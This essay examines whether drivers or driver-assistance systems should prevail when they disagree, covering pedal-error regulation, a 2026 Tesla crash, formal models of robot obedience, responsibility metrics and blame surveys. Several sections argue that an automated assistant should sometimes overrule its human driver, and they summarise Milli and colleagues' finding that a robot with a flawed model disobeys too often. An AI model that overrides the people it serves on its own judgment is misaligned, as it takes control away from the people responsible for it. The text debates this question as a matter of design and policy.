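Since July 2024, all new cars sold in the European Union must have intelligent speed assistance, which responds to speeding with a warning or by pushing back on the accelerator pedal. The driver must be able to exceed the limit and to switch the system off, so European law lets the driver prevail. One argument for this is that cameras misread signs and maps go out of date, so a hard limit could hold a car at 50 km/h on a motorway. The argument weakens as the excess grows, because few such errors could justify driving past houses at twice the limit.

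These rules do not establish a general principle that the human must always prevail. Since a 2016 amendment, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic has allowed assistance systems that meet the UN's technical regulations, and it requires an override or an off switch only for systems that don't.

### The argument for the driver

The case for human authority is that when driver and assistant disagree, the driver should prevail. The driver may know something the assistant does not and bears responsibility for the drive, and people have a claim to direct their own actions.

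The dark object is an example of the first premise, because only the driver has understood the scene. But a driver can also know less than the assistant, as the Michigan drivers did when an obstacle was hidden from them. Because the driver *may* know more, the assistant has good reason to treat a turn of the wheel as evidence, by Bayesian inference or otherwise. That possibility justifies giving the driver a veto only if drivers usually know more when the two disagree.

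The premise about responsibility appeals to fairness, since it seems wrong to hold people responsible for a movement of the car that they could not prevent. This shows that the same party should have both authority and responsibility, but not that this party should be the driver. A legislature could let the assistant override the driver in emergencies and hold its manufacturer responsible for the results. Even with a veto, a driver who has only half a second to use it is responsible for the outcome but has little power to change it.

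Self-direction is a strong reason to let drivers choose their route, their speed and how they take a bend. It is a much weaker reason when the risk falls on a pedestrian who never agreed to it. It also does not apply to slips, such as pressing the accelerator when meaning to brake. The driver has not chosen to accelerate, so an assistant that blocks the pedal is doing what the driver wanted.

### The argument for the assistant

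The case for letting the assistant prevail rests partly on its faster reactions. A surprised driver often needs more than a second to start braking, and a car at 25 m/s covers more than 25 metres in that time. An assistant can act in a fraction of that time, but if its response is wrong, acting so fast leaves the driver less time to undo it.

Defenders of the assistant add that some driver errors are easy to recognise, such as flooring the accelerator in front of a wall. But EVKX's *Pedal Misapplication Prevention*, a guide for owners of electric cars, points out that a driver who presses hard near an obstacle may want to get up a ramp or through a gap, and the system has to distinguish these deliberate actions from slips. Its ability to do so is limited by how accurately its sensors detect the surroundings.

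The last premise, that other people's lives are at stake, is true, but it favours whichever party is wrong less often, and a car that stops for no reason endangers the people behind it. Software also repeats its errors in every car that runs it, so a million cars will all fail to recognise the same kind of tyre fragment, whereas drivers mostly make their mistakes independently.

So neither argument establishes that one party should always win. The crux is how often the driver is right in a given kind of disagreement, and how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the driver is right, B the harm of a bad intervention and M the harm of a missed one. Overruling the driver does less expected harm if

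(1 − p)·M > p·B, or p < M/(M + B)

If wrongly overriding the driver is as bad as wrongly deferring to them, as it may be when the driver and assistant steer in opposite directions, the assistant should prevail only when the driver is probably wrong. When the driver tries to accelerate towards a wall, a mistaken refusal delays them by a few seconds, but a mistaken acceleration may kill someone. If the mistaken acceleration is 20 times as harmful as the mistaken refusal, the assistant should refuse even if the driver is right 95% of the time.

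### When following orders does worse

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) modelled this choice mathematically in *Should Robots be Obedient?* At each step, a human gives an order and a robot decides whether to follow it. As in an assistance game, both receive the same reward, but only the human knows θ, a set of weights on the features of the robot's action. In a car, these features might include its speed and its distance from obstacles. The robot has to learn θ from the orders, some of which are poor.

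The robot's obedience is the probability that it does what the human ordered. Its autonomy advantage is the extra reward it can expect compared with obeying:

Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(human's order)]

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. The best possible robot computes its average estimate of θ from the orders so far and takes the best action for that estimate. On average it does at least as well as the obedient robot, because it can always choose to obey. It obeys every order only if the human never makes a mistake. As it learns more about θ, it comes to follow only the correct orders. An error-prone human eventually gains more from such a robot but has to wait longer, because poor orders provide less information about θ.

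An example with invented numbers shows how a car can make fewer errors by disobeying its driver. In 1,000 situations where the car is stopped in front of a wall, the driver wants to hold it still in 990 and to pull away hard in 10. In 2% of the 990, the driver presses the accelerator instead of the brake, so there are about 20 mistaken presses and 10 deliberate ones. A car that always obeys makes about 20 errors, while a car that blocks every hard press of the accelerator makes 10, all of them harmless delays.

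Now suppose the wall is really a ramp, which the assistant's model does not include. Drivers at the ramp want to accelerate in 500 of 1,000 cases, and 2% of the other 500 press the wrong pedal. The assistant still blocks every hard press, so it makes 500 errors, while the obedient car makes 10.

Milli and colleagues found a similar reversal in simulations. When the robot's model lacked features that the human cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model was much less harmful. The robot then obeyed too often, but it still did better than one that always obeyed.

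The dark object is a missing feature of this kind. In the assistant's model, the driver's swerve has only drawbacks, since it takes the car out of its lane and throws the passengers sideways. If no sensible preferences would make the swerve the best action, the robot in this model will refuse the order because its own model cannot explain the swerve.

Their remedy is a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks how often it would have made the same choice itself after seeing only that one order. With the method of inference they recommend, its choice should nearly always match the order. If the two often differ, the robot's model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. There is no time for such a trial when a tyre fragment is two seconds away, but a carmaker could run a similar check on recorded drives before giving an assistant the power to overrule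 drivers.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should, for now, err on the side of obedience. This advice is sensible when the person giving the orders also bears the consequences, as in their model. On a road, obeying the driver is not the cautious choice if the driver's mistake would harm a pedestrian.

### Testing the rules

The table applies the four rules to four cases. In the first case, the dark object is solid, the driver is alert and the left lane is empty.

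| Case | Driver always prevails | Assistant prevails in defined emergencies | Stronger or longer input wins | Authority follows driver state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve around the dark object | Car clears it | Depends on whether leaving the lane counts as an emergency | Car clears it if the driver pushes hard enough in time | Car clears it if the assistant rates the driver as alert |
| False emergency braking | Driver can cancel it | Car keeps braking | Driver can cancel it with a firm press | Driver can cancel it if rated as alert |
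| Drowsy driver leaves the lane | Light steering works unless the driver resists | Assistant steers back | Light steering usually works | Assistant steers back |
| Accelerator pressed by mistake | Car accelerates | Assistant blocks it if the definition covers it | Car accelerates | Car accelerates if the driver is alert |

In the case of the dark object, letting the driver prevail is clearly best. But if the driver has not seen a car in the left lane, the same rule allows a crash. The European limit of 50 newtons for steering is a fair compromise, because drivers are unlikely to miss a push of that size and can still overcome it.

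False braking is the strongest argument for letting the driver override the assistant. Suppose the assistant mistakes a patch of tar for an obstacle and brakes at 8 m/s² from 25 m/s. A car following 25 metres behind brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later and hits the first car at a relative speed of 12 m/s (43 km/h). If the first driver cancels the braking after one second and holds the remaining speed, the cars get no closer than 13 metres. If the assistant prevailed in emergencies, the driver could not cancel the braking and the cars would crash, because the assistant would classify the tar as an emergency.

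Regulators can also make false braking rarer. The emergency braking rule that NHTSA issued in 2024 includes two tests in which the car must not brake hard, one where it drives over a steel plate in the road and one where it passes between two parked cars.

When the driver is drowsy, there is often no disagreement to resolve. If a light push is enough to return the car to its lane, the assistant needs only permission to steer. A conflict arises if the driver wakes with a start and jerks the wheel. There is a case for resisting the driver for a moment, because a person who has just woken up has not yet looked at the road. If the driver does not respond after the car is back in its lane, the assistant should slow down and stop. Otherwise, the car will continue at 90 km/h with the driver asleep.

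### Pressing the wrong pedal

Three of the four rules can fail when the driver presses the accelerator by mistake. Letting the stronger or longer input win is perhaps the worst of them. Drivers who believe their foot is on the brake will press harder when the car fails to slow down, which the rule treats as a stronger intention to accelerate.

The UN has chosen the remaining option, which is to let the system overrule the driver in a defined emergency. Its Regulation No. 175 covers "acceleration control for pedal error". Sensors detect objects in front of and behind the car, and the system prevents sudden acceleration towards them. Japan proposed the rule. UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for 'pedal error'* reports that older drivers there are eight times as likely as drivers of other ages to press the wrong pedal. The rule covers only cars with automatic transmission, which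 account for seven in eight pedal errors in British crash data, according to RoadSafe (2024).

The regulation took effect on 23 June 2025, and the United Nations treaty record lists 59 parties. An amended version, in force since 11 January 2026, extends it to light goods vehicles and adds test scenarios, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Entry into force* (2026). But GlobalAutoRegs' *Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (GTR)* (2026), a report on a meeting in May 2026, notes that no vehicle had yet been certified. Several carmakers already sell cars with their own systems, which respond to stationary objects and pedestrians, but GlobalAutoRegs warns that their performance figures cannot be compared with one another or with the regulation. Experts working on a related global rule are still studying how near an obstacle should be, how fast drivers press the pedal by mistake, and whether walls should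 count as obstacles.

Two UN regulations give opposite meanings to pressing the accelerator to the floor. Under the emergency braking rule, it can show that the driver is aware of the danger and wants the car to stop braking, whereas under the pedal error rule it can show that the driver has made a mistake. The first reading is sensible at speed on an open road and the second at a crawl in a car park, but a driver can panic in either setting.

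Lifting off the accelerator and pressing it again might be a better signal of intent. A driver trapped on a level crossing with a train coming needs to be able to drive through the barrier, and this action would delay that driver by perhaps half a second. Someone who has confused the pedals is less likely to do it, because they think they are already braking. This would need testing with drivers, because some will pump the wrong pedal.

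### The Texas house crash

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told first responders that the car was on "autopilot", but the system was Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, released preliminary findings on 15 July. According to its *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged FSD and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) on a residential street with a 30 mph limit. It went straight into a house at a junction where the street ends and traffic has to turn right. The road was dry, and the crash happened in clear weather and daylight. The agency has not determined the probable cause or explained why the driver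 pressed the pedal.

Accounts of the final seconds come from court records and remain allegations. FOX 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident* reports that the car signalled left and began to turn into a side street, and that the accelerator then went down, the steering wheel turned right, and pedal pressure reached 100% within six seconds. Investigators say they found no braking in the final minute, no stuck pedal and no mechanical fault, according to KPRC's *Driver charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Katy area home* (2026).

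Investigators believe the driver acted recklessly. They point to phone searches from weeks earlier, including "Tesla FSD too timid", which ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) also reports. The driver claims he "passed out". Hospital tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or common street drugs. The driver faces a manslaughter charge and had not entered a plea by mid-July, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). The victim's family has sued both the driver and Tesla.

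The searches fit an impatient driver who wanted the car to go faster, but they are little evidence of what happened that evening. A blackout remains possible, since the tests rule out only some of its causes. The driver may also have pressed the wrong pedal, but this is not established, and neither the driver nor the investigators have suggested it in these accounts.

The fatal Tesla crash in Texas shows what happens when the accelerator has final authority. The car would have accelerated whether the driver pressing the pedal was reckless, confused or unconscious. A rule that gave control to whichever input lasted longer would have changed nothing, because the driver was still pressing the pedal after the crash, according to a Tesla executive quoted in ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026).

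A pedal error system designed for car parks would probably not have helped either, because the house would have been too far away to count as a nearby obstacle when the acceleration began. Even from 30 mph, a car accelerating at 6 m/s² needs more than 70 metres to reach 73 mph, the speed in the court records.

A limit on engine power could have helped even if no one knew why the driver pressed the pedal. If the car had been limited to one and a half times the speed limit on residential streets, which here means 45 mph, it would have carried less than 40% of the kinetic energy it had at 73 mph, and the driver or the assistant would have had more time to brake. Such a cap could be wrong if the map is out of date, and it would occasionally slow someone rushing to a hospital. These drawbacks are small compared with the harm a car can do at 73 mph in a street of houses, and the driver would keep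 full control of the steering and the brakes.

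## Measuring who caused a joint outcome

In the Texas crash, investigators could attribute the acceleration to the driver because pressing the accelerator overrode the assistant. Attribution is harder when the driver and the assistant both steer. Causal responsibility is the extent to which an agent's action or omission brought about an outcome, whether or not the agent deserves blame. A driver who faints with a foot on the accelerator causes the crash that follows, even if nobody would blame them.

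The vehicle command alone does not show who caused a crash. Suppose the car adds the two inputs on the earlier scale, from −1 (full right) to +1 (full left), and a command of 0 takes it straight into the dark object. Neither party may have steered, or the driver may have steered left at +0.5 and the assistant cancelled this with −0.5. Identifying the cause requires knowing both inputs and the rule that combines them. Steering harder might have let the driver clear the object if the car adds the inputs, but it would have changed nothing if the assistant's input replaces the driver's.

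### Would the crash have happened anyway?

Under the usual counterfactual test, an agent's action or omission is a "but-for" cause of a crash if the crash would not have happened had the agent acted otherwise.

When either party could have prevented an outcome but neither did, each omission is a but-for cause of it. George and colleagues created this situation in their simulator study of silent failures. In every automated run, the assistant followed a path into a motorcyclist, as if it had failed to detect them, and the driver had to steer away. If the driver did not, the crash would have been avoided had either the assistant detected the motorcyclist or the driver turned the wheel. The drivers could not control the pedals, so their failure to brake could not be a cause.

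In a bad intervention, the driver steers around the object and the assistant pushes the car into it. The assistant's push is a but-for cause of the collision, but the driver's steering is not, because the car would have hit the object even if the driver had not steered. If the driver could have overpowered the assistant, however, the driver's failure to use more force is also a but-for cause. Whether the driver counts as a cause therefore depends on which alternative action the investigator considers.

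The answer also depends on whether the other party's behaviour stays the same in the imagined case. In the earlier game with one number, the driver pushes left by 2/3, the assistant pushes right by 1/3, and the car moves 0.67 metres. Suppose the car needed to move 1.2 metres to miss the object. If the assistant had been passive and the driver had pushed just as hard, the car would have moved 1.33 metres and missed it. But the driver pushed that hard only because the assistant resisted. With a passive assistant, the driver would have steered by 1/2, moved the car 1 metre and hit the object. For the last half-second before a crash, it makes more sense to keep the driver's input fixed, because the driver has no time to readjust.

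### When either input would have been enough

Now suppose a lorry is in the left lane, and any command of 0.6 or more steers the car into the lorry. The driver and the assistant both steer left at 0.7. If only one of them had steered, the car would still have hit the lorry, so neither input is a but-for cause, even though the car would have stayed in its lane if neither had steered.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with such cases by changing the circumstances until one agent's action becomes decisive. If N is the smallest number of other changes this takes, the agent's degree of responsibility is

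1/(N + 1)

When a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so N is 0 and the degree is 1. After an 11–0 win, five other voters would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so the degree is 1/6. In the lorry case, the driver's steering becomes decisive if the assistant does not steer, and vice versa. Each requires one change, so each has a degree of 1/2. In the missed intervention, each omission is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

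These degrees can add up to more than 1, because they are not shares of a whole. In an example from Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3, and both back the winner. The first voter has a degree of 1. The second has a degree of 1/2, because their 3 votes would be decisive if the first voter split 4–4. Similarly, if the driver steers towards the lorry at 0.8 and the assistant at 0.3, the driver's degree is 1 and the assistant's is 1/2.

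The measure counts the changes needed but ignores the size of each input, which is a serious weakness for steering. If the assistant had steered left by only 0.01, its degree would still be 1/2, because that input would have been decisive if the driver had steered by 0.595.

The order of events can matter as well. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. Both throws are causes if the model includes only who threw, but only Suzy's is a cause if it also includes whose rock hit the bottle. Likewise, if the assistant's swerve had already made the collision with the lorry unavoidable, the driver's later turn of the wheel was not a cause.

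### What each party could have known

Chockler and Halpern define a separate "degree of blame", which is an agent's expected degree of responsibility given what it knew before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

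If steering back causes a crash whenever the driver is avoiding something, and only then, the assistant that put the probability of an evasive swerve at 64% has a degree of blame of 0.64 for steering back. An assistant whose hypotheses do not include avoidance has a degree of 0, so a designer could lower the number by leaving out possibilities. Chockler and Halpern point out that a court may instead consider what an agent should have known. By that standard, the second assistant could also have a degree of blame of 0.64. The degree of blame does not determine whether anyone deserves blame, and ordinary people may judge the case differently.

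Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, also apply a standard for what an AI system should take into account. In their model, the system decides alone when it is confident and otherwise flags the case for a human. They compare each bad outcome with what a human working alone would have produced. If the human would have avoided it, they hold the system and the designer of the flagging responsible. If the human would have failed too, they hold the human responsible for flagged cases, and the system and the designer responsible for unflagged ones.

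They acknowledge that a flag would not have changed the outcome in the unflagged case, so this part of the scheme is a rule about good conduct rather than a measure of causation. The scheme also ignores how much time the human has to respond. It assumes that a human decides a flagged case as well as they would have alone, which is reasonable for grading essays, one of the case studies. But a driver warned half a second before impact is in a much worse position than one who has been steering all along.

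### Counting the options that remain

All these tests compare what an agent did with something else it might have done. In traffic, "doing nothing" is a poor comparison, because a car that keeps going or stands still also affects everyone around it. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, therefore compare an agent's action with a prescribed default, which they call a *move de rigueur*. They count the actions that the agent leaves open to another agent without a collision:

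score = (n_default − n_actual) / n_default

Here n_default is the number of feasible actions the other agent would have if the first agent followed the default, and n_actual is the number it actually has. Scores range from −1 to 1. A positive score means the first agent has taken options away, and a negative score means it has added some.

In the published lane example, two agents are in a row of grid cells, and the default is to stay put. If the left agent stays, the right agent has six feasible moves: one cell left, staying put, or one to four cells right. If the left agent moves one cell right, the right agent can no longer move left and has five feasible moves. The score is (6 − 5)/6 = 0.17.

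Unlike a degree of responsibility, this score does not require a crash, so an investigator could also use it for near misses. But it depends heavily on the default. If the default is for both agents to move two cells to the right, the right-hand agent has only four feasible moves when the other follows it. The same one-cell move leaves the right-hand agent with five, so the score becomes (4 − 5)/4 = −0.25.

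*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to continuous motion, because real vehicles do not choose from a short list of moves. An action is now an acceleration in any direction, up to a maximum size, that stays constant for a short period. The program divides the possible accelerations into small blocks, rejects any block that could lead to a collision, and measures the total size of the rest. In one example, a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and reduces the pedestrian's feasible accelerations by 30%, so the robot scores 0.3.

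The continuous version produces surprising results when two agents' paths cross, because slowing down can take away the other agent's options, while speeding up gets the first agent out of the way. It also shares a problem with the but-for test. If two agents accelerate towards a third standing between them, the third may have no safe action left, yet each of the other two scores zero because the third would still be trapped if either one had stopped.

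In *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) solve this by switching the actions of a whole group to the default at once. The two agents then have a positive score as a group. An algorithm searches for the smallest groups that reduce the affected agent's options. In a simulated crossing with seven pedestrians and a robot, the robot restricted three pedestrians according to individual scores and all seven according to group scores. These simulations returned to a grid with discrete moves, so the group version still needs testing with continuous motion.

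A group score does not divide responsibility among the group's members. For that, the 2026 study suggests Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. Applied to a crash, the method switches the driver and the assistant to their defaults one after the other. In each order, whoever's switch prevents the crash gets a 1, and each one's Shapley value is their average over both orders. The table compares this method with the other tests, using "no steering" as the default in the two lorry cases.

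| Case | But-for cause | Degree of responsibility (driver, assistant) | Shapley value (driver, assistant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed intervention that either could have prevented | Both | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Both steer towards the lorry at 0.7 | Neither | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Driver steers towards it at 0.8, assistant at 0.3 | Driver | 1, 1/2 | 1, 0 |

Shapley values add up to 1 in these cases, which is convenient for dividing a repair bill. But they are the same whether either party could have prevented the crash alone or both would have had to act differently. A designer needs to know which of these was true, because one reliable safeguard would have been enough in the missed intervention but not in the lorry case.

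### Applying the count to a single car

The following illustration adapts the published metric to a driver and an assistant in one car. Suppose the driver can steer left by 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and a command of at least 0.2 clears the dark object. With a passive assistant, five of the six settings are safe. If the assistant steers right by 0.6, only 0.8 and 1 are still safe. With passivity as the default, the assistant's score is

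(5 − 2)/5 = 0.6

Unlike the vehicle command, this captures how little room for error the assistant left the driver. It probably understates the problem, because the two remaining options are also the most violent.

An investigator should calculate the driver's score too. In the Michigan experiment, drivers who refused to let go of the wheel left the assistant fewer ways to avoid an obstacle that only it could detect.

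The adaptation works poorly because the metric was designed for agents with separate bodies and paths. A driver and an assistant share one path, so an option can be safe without giving the driver any control. Suppose the assistant replaces the driver's input entirely and swerves around the object. All six of the driver's settings are now "safe", and the assistant scores (5 − 6)/5 = −0.2, as if it had given the driver more freedom, even though the driver cannot influence the car at all. For a shared car, the count should include only options that take the car along different paths.

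The choice of default is an even bigger problem. If the default is to keep the car in its lane by steering right at 0.6, then doing so scores 0. If the default is to help an evasive driver by adding 0.2 to the left, all six settings would have been safe, and the same action scores (6 − 2)/6 = 0.67. A carmaker that chose its own default could make almost any design look harmless. George and colleagues call designing acceptable defaults an open challenge, and in the 2025 version they recommend involving people from several fields. At a minimum, someone other than the carmaker should set the default before any crash.

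### Measuring influence by information

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the human's average influence over many events. Their measure uses entropy, H, which is the amount of uncertainty about a variable:

Human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action that the whole system carries out, and Y is everything the automation sensed, calculated and chose. The ratio is the fraction of the uncertainty about Z that remains once Y is known. It is 0 if the automation completely determines the action and 1 if knowing Y does not help predict Z.

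Suppose an assistant recommends braking in half of all cases, and the driver follows its advice 90% of the time, whether or not the advice is to brake. The uncertainty about whether the car brakes is 1 bit before the recommendation is known and 0.47 bits afterward. The driver's share of responsibility is therefore 47%, although the driver disagrees with the assistant in only 10% of cases.

A human can have final authority but very little causal influence. In Douer and Meyer's example, a human always has the final say over a weapon system. The human's share of causal influence fell below 20% when the automation was more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, because a rational operator would mostly follow it. A large share is not necessarily a good sign, since a driver who ignored the assistant and braked at random would have a share of 100%.

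They argue that a measure like Chockler and Halpern's has limited value for designers because it concerns actions and an outcome that are already known. Their own measure can predict the human's role before a system goes on sale. However, it assumes that the human and the automation behave stably, whereas drivers adapt to assistants and carmakers update the software.

The measure also cannot be applied to a single crash, which supplies only one value of each variable. Douer and Meyer (2023) propose other measures for single events in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. They put the human contribution at zero when a car brakes automatically without the driver's involvement. A counterfactual test could give a different result for false braking, because a driver who had time to cancel it but did not may be a but-for cause of the resulting rear-end collision.

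When the human makes the final decision, one method measures how much of the information behind it came from the human and how reasonable the decision was. The method's numerical example is abstract but would fit a collision warning. The probability of an obstacle is 72% based on the warning alone, 1% based on what the driver sees, and 8% based on both. Since the combined estimate is much closer to the driver's own, the driver contributed 79% of the information. If the driver ignores the warning and hits an obstacle, the decision still gets the top score of 1 for reasonableness, because it was the better choice on the evidence available.

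Separating influence from reasonableness is useful, but the reasonableness score for the worse choice depends on the arbitrary unit used to measure payoffs. The score is e raised to the difference in expected payoff. In this example the difference is −16, so braking scores practically 0. Expressing the same payoffs in units ten times as large changes the difference to −1.6 and braking's score to about 0.2.

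For a single crash, I would put less weight on any one score than on explicit counterfactuals: what would have happened if the assistant had been passive, if it had braked, or if the driver had steered harder.

### What the car has to record

An investigator can answer such questions only if the car has kept the right data. The table lists what these tests require.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
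|---|---|
| Driver's steering and pedal inputs, separate from the assistant's | Whether they agreed, and what would have happened without one of them |
| Applied command, with the combination rule and software version | Whether a different input could have changed the car's path |
| Objects the assistant detected, and its confidence in them | What it could have known, and which actions looked safe |
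| Signs of what the driver saw, such as gaze direction | Whether the driver could have been expected to act |
| Warnings and forces on the wheel | What the assistant communicated to the driver |
| Times of all these events on one clock | Who acted first, and how long the other had to respond |

A record that the assistant was on does not show whether it was influencing the steering. In the traded-control mode that George and colleagues tested, the assistant gave up all its steering authority when the driver's torque exceeded 0.2 newton-metres, and it began to take authority back only after the torque had stayed below that level for more than a second. The record also needs precise timing. At 25 m/s, a car that records data every half-second travels 12.5 metres between entries, so the data might not show whether the driver or the assistant swerved first.

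NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* notes that American rules do not require recording how partial or advanced driving automation operates. In 2017, after investigating the first fatal Autopilot crash, the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation to define the data needed to understand such crashes, including the vehicle's control status and the frequency and duration of control actions.

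The problem came up again in the NTSB's investigation of two fatal crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es in partial automation mode hit stationary vehicles at highway speeds. The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Blames Ford BlueCruise In Fatal Crashes, Asks For Federal Oversight* reports the agency's concern that, without a federal recording requirement, manufacturers often lack the information they must report under NHTSA's crash-reporting order.

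Even the data that the NTSB requested in 2017 would be incomplete in the case of the dark object. Records of control actions could show that the driver steered left and the assistant pushed right, but not whether the assistant's sensors had detected anything in the road.

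## Who people blame, and who deserves it

A record of who steered, and when, can help establish what caused a crash, but not who deserves blame for it. Surveys can measure whom people blame, but who deserves blame is a moral question that a majority can get wrong. The two questions are still connected, because jurors bring ordinary intuitions to court, and a carmaker that expects the public to blame drivers has less reason to improve its driver-assistance system.

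### Blame for bad and missed interventions

Awad and colleagues asked Americans on the crowdworking site Mechanical Turk about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. In the first experiment, each of 786 participants read about one type of car, which had a primary and a secondary driver. Each driver could be a human or a machine. Participants read about one bad intervention and one missed intervention, then rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death. Participants answered the two questions similarly, so the researchers combined the ratings.

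| Primary driver | Secondary driver | Bad intervention (primary, secondary) | Missed intervention (primary, secondary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 21, 84 | 74, 74 |
| Human | Machine | 19, 84 | 78, 53 |
| Machine | Human | 16, 87 | 57, 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 22, 81 | 68, 69 |

After a bad intervention, participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, human and machine alike. After a missed intervention, when both drivers had erred, they blamed a machine less if it shared the car with a human. As primary driver, the machine's blame score was 57.22 with a human monitor and 68.02 with a machine monitor, although it had done the same thing in both cases. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the difference.

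The human's own score hardly changed. Humans scored 73 to 78 when they shared a car with a machine and 74 when they shared it with another human. So in this experiment, the human's presence mostly reduced the blame on the machine and added little to the blame on the human.

The second experiment compared shared cars with cars that had a single driver, and 382 people rated the shared ones. A machine driving alone received a blame score of 75.6 for failing to swerve, compared with 59.5 when a human monitor also failed to act. A company could therefore reduce the blame on its software by about 16 points by putting a human behind the wheel, even if that person didn't intervene.

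In the third experiment, 586 people judged dilemmas in shared cars, where the drivers had to hit either one pedestrian or five. Ratings after a missed intervention fell to between 36 and 42, and Awad and colleagues reported no effect of whether the driver was human or machine. They point out that staying on course towards five people, instead of swerving into someone who was safe, may not count as an error. The difference may also have shrunk without disappearing. Human drivers still scored 2 to 5 points higher than machines in the same role, and when the team later excluded the ratings of programmers, a small difference became statistically significant.

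The size of the main effect is also uncertain. When the team later presented missed interventions as news stories to a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap between human and machine was only 2.6 points. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will let carmakers off when both parties err, and they suggest federal safety rules. A gap of 2.6 points is a weak reason for such rules, though there may be better ones. Jurors also hear far more evidence than survey participants, and a Florida jury has already held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash.

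### Blame for drivers who were less able to act

Awad and colleagues did not tell participants whether the human could realistically have intervened. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether this information matters. They recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five scenarios. In all of them, a partially automated car that has driven well for a long time meets a situation it cannot handle and asks the driver, Robyn, to take over at once. Robyn fails to do so and the car crashes.

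Only Robyn's behaviour before the request varied. Robyn was paying attention, looking for a podcast for a few seconds, briefly wondering what to have for dinner, reading news on the car's screen for a few minutes, or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants rated Robyn's awareness and ability to take over, then how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer were.

Participants understood that distraction makes a driver less aware and less able to take over. The fitted equations imply that they rated awareness at an average of about 81 out of 100 for the attentive Robyn and 34 for the distracted one. For the ability to take over, the averages were about 75 and 41. Yet participants held the distracted Robyn more responsible than the attentive one. Their ratings of ability had no detectable effect on blame, and they didn't shift any of it to the car or the manufacturer. It also didn't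 matter whether Robyn had chosen the distraction or simply drifted off.

Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, but part of it is easy to defend. People who read the news when they should be watching the road have reduced their own ability to act, and that doesn't excuse them any more than drinking would. Blaming drivers for thinking about dinner is much harder to defend, because nobody decides to have such thoughts and a monotonous task makes them more likely. The participants may not have known this, because the scenarios did not explain how hard supervision is, and 201 of the 250 had rarely or never driven a partially automated car.

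### Later studies

Recent experiments agree only in part. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 people judged responsibility for mistakes by two-member teams that processed bank loans, such as rejecting qualified applicants from a protected group. The scenarios did not indicate which member was at fault. Participants assigned a human member 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was a second human. They did so even when they had to imagine themselves as the member being judged. The researchers attribute the effect to a belief that an AI has little freedom to act outside its instructions. This may also explain why Awad's participants blamed machines less, although a loan decision allows much more time for thought than a swerve.

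Professionals may take on responsibility in the same way. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at a Japanese fire station who would be most responsible for a crash by an ambulance that drives itself without the crew touching the wheel or pedals. For ordinary driving, 21 named the crew and 8 named the driving system or its manufacturer. For emergency driving, 19 named the crew and 9 named the system or manufacturer. Most respondents therefore blamed people in their own job, though results from one small station are only a hint.

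In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies, with 628 participants, on driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted autonomously. Participants blamed whichever had violated a norm, and they blamed humans and machines equally for doing so. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. But in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, however difficult the situation.

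These results can't be reconciled by saying that humans get extra blame only when their job is to supervise, because in Awad's table the human scored higher than the machine even when the machine was the monitor. Another possible explanation is that people judge a machine differently when they can compare it with a human. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, which examines how people blame owners and what they own, raises this problem about its own experiments, in which participants always judged both parties. A test for cars would have some people rate only the assistant and others rate both.

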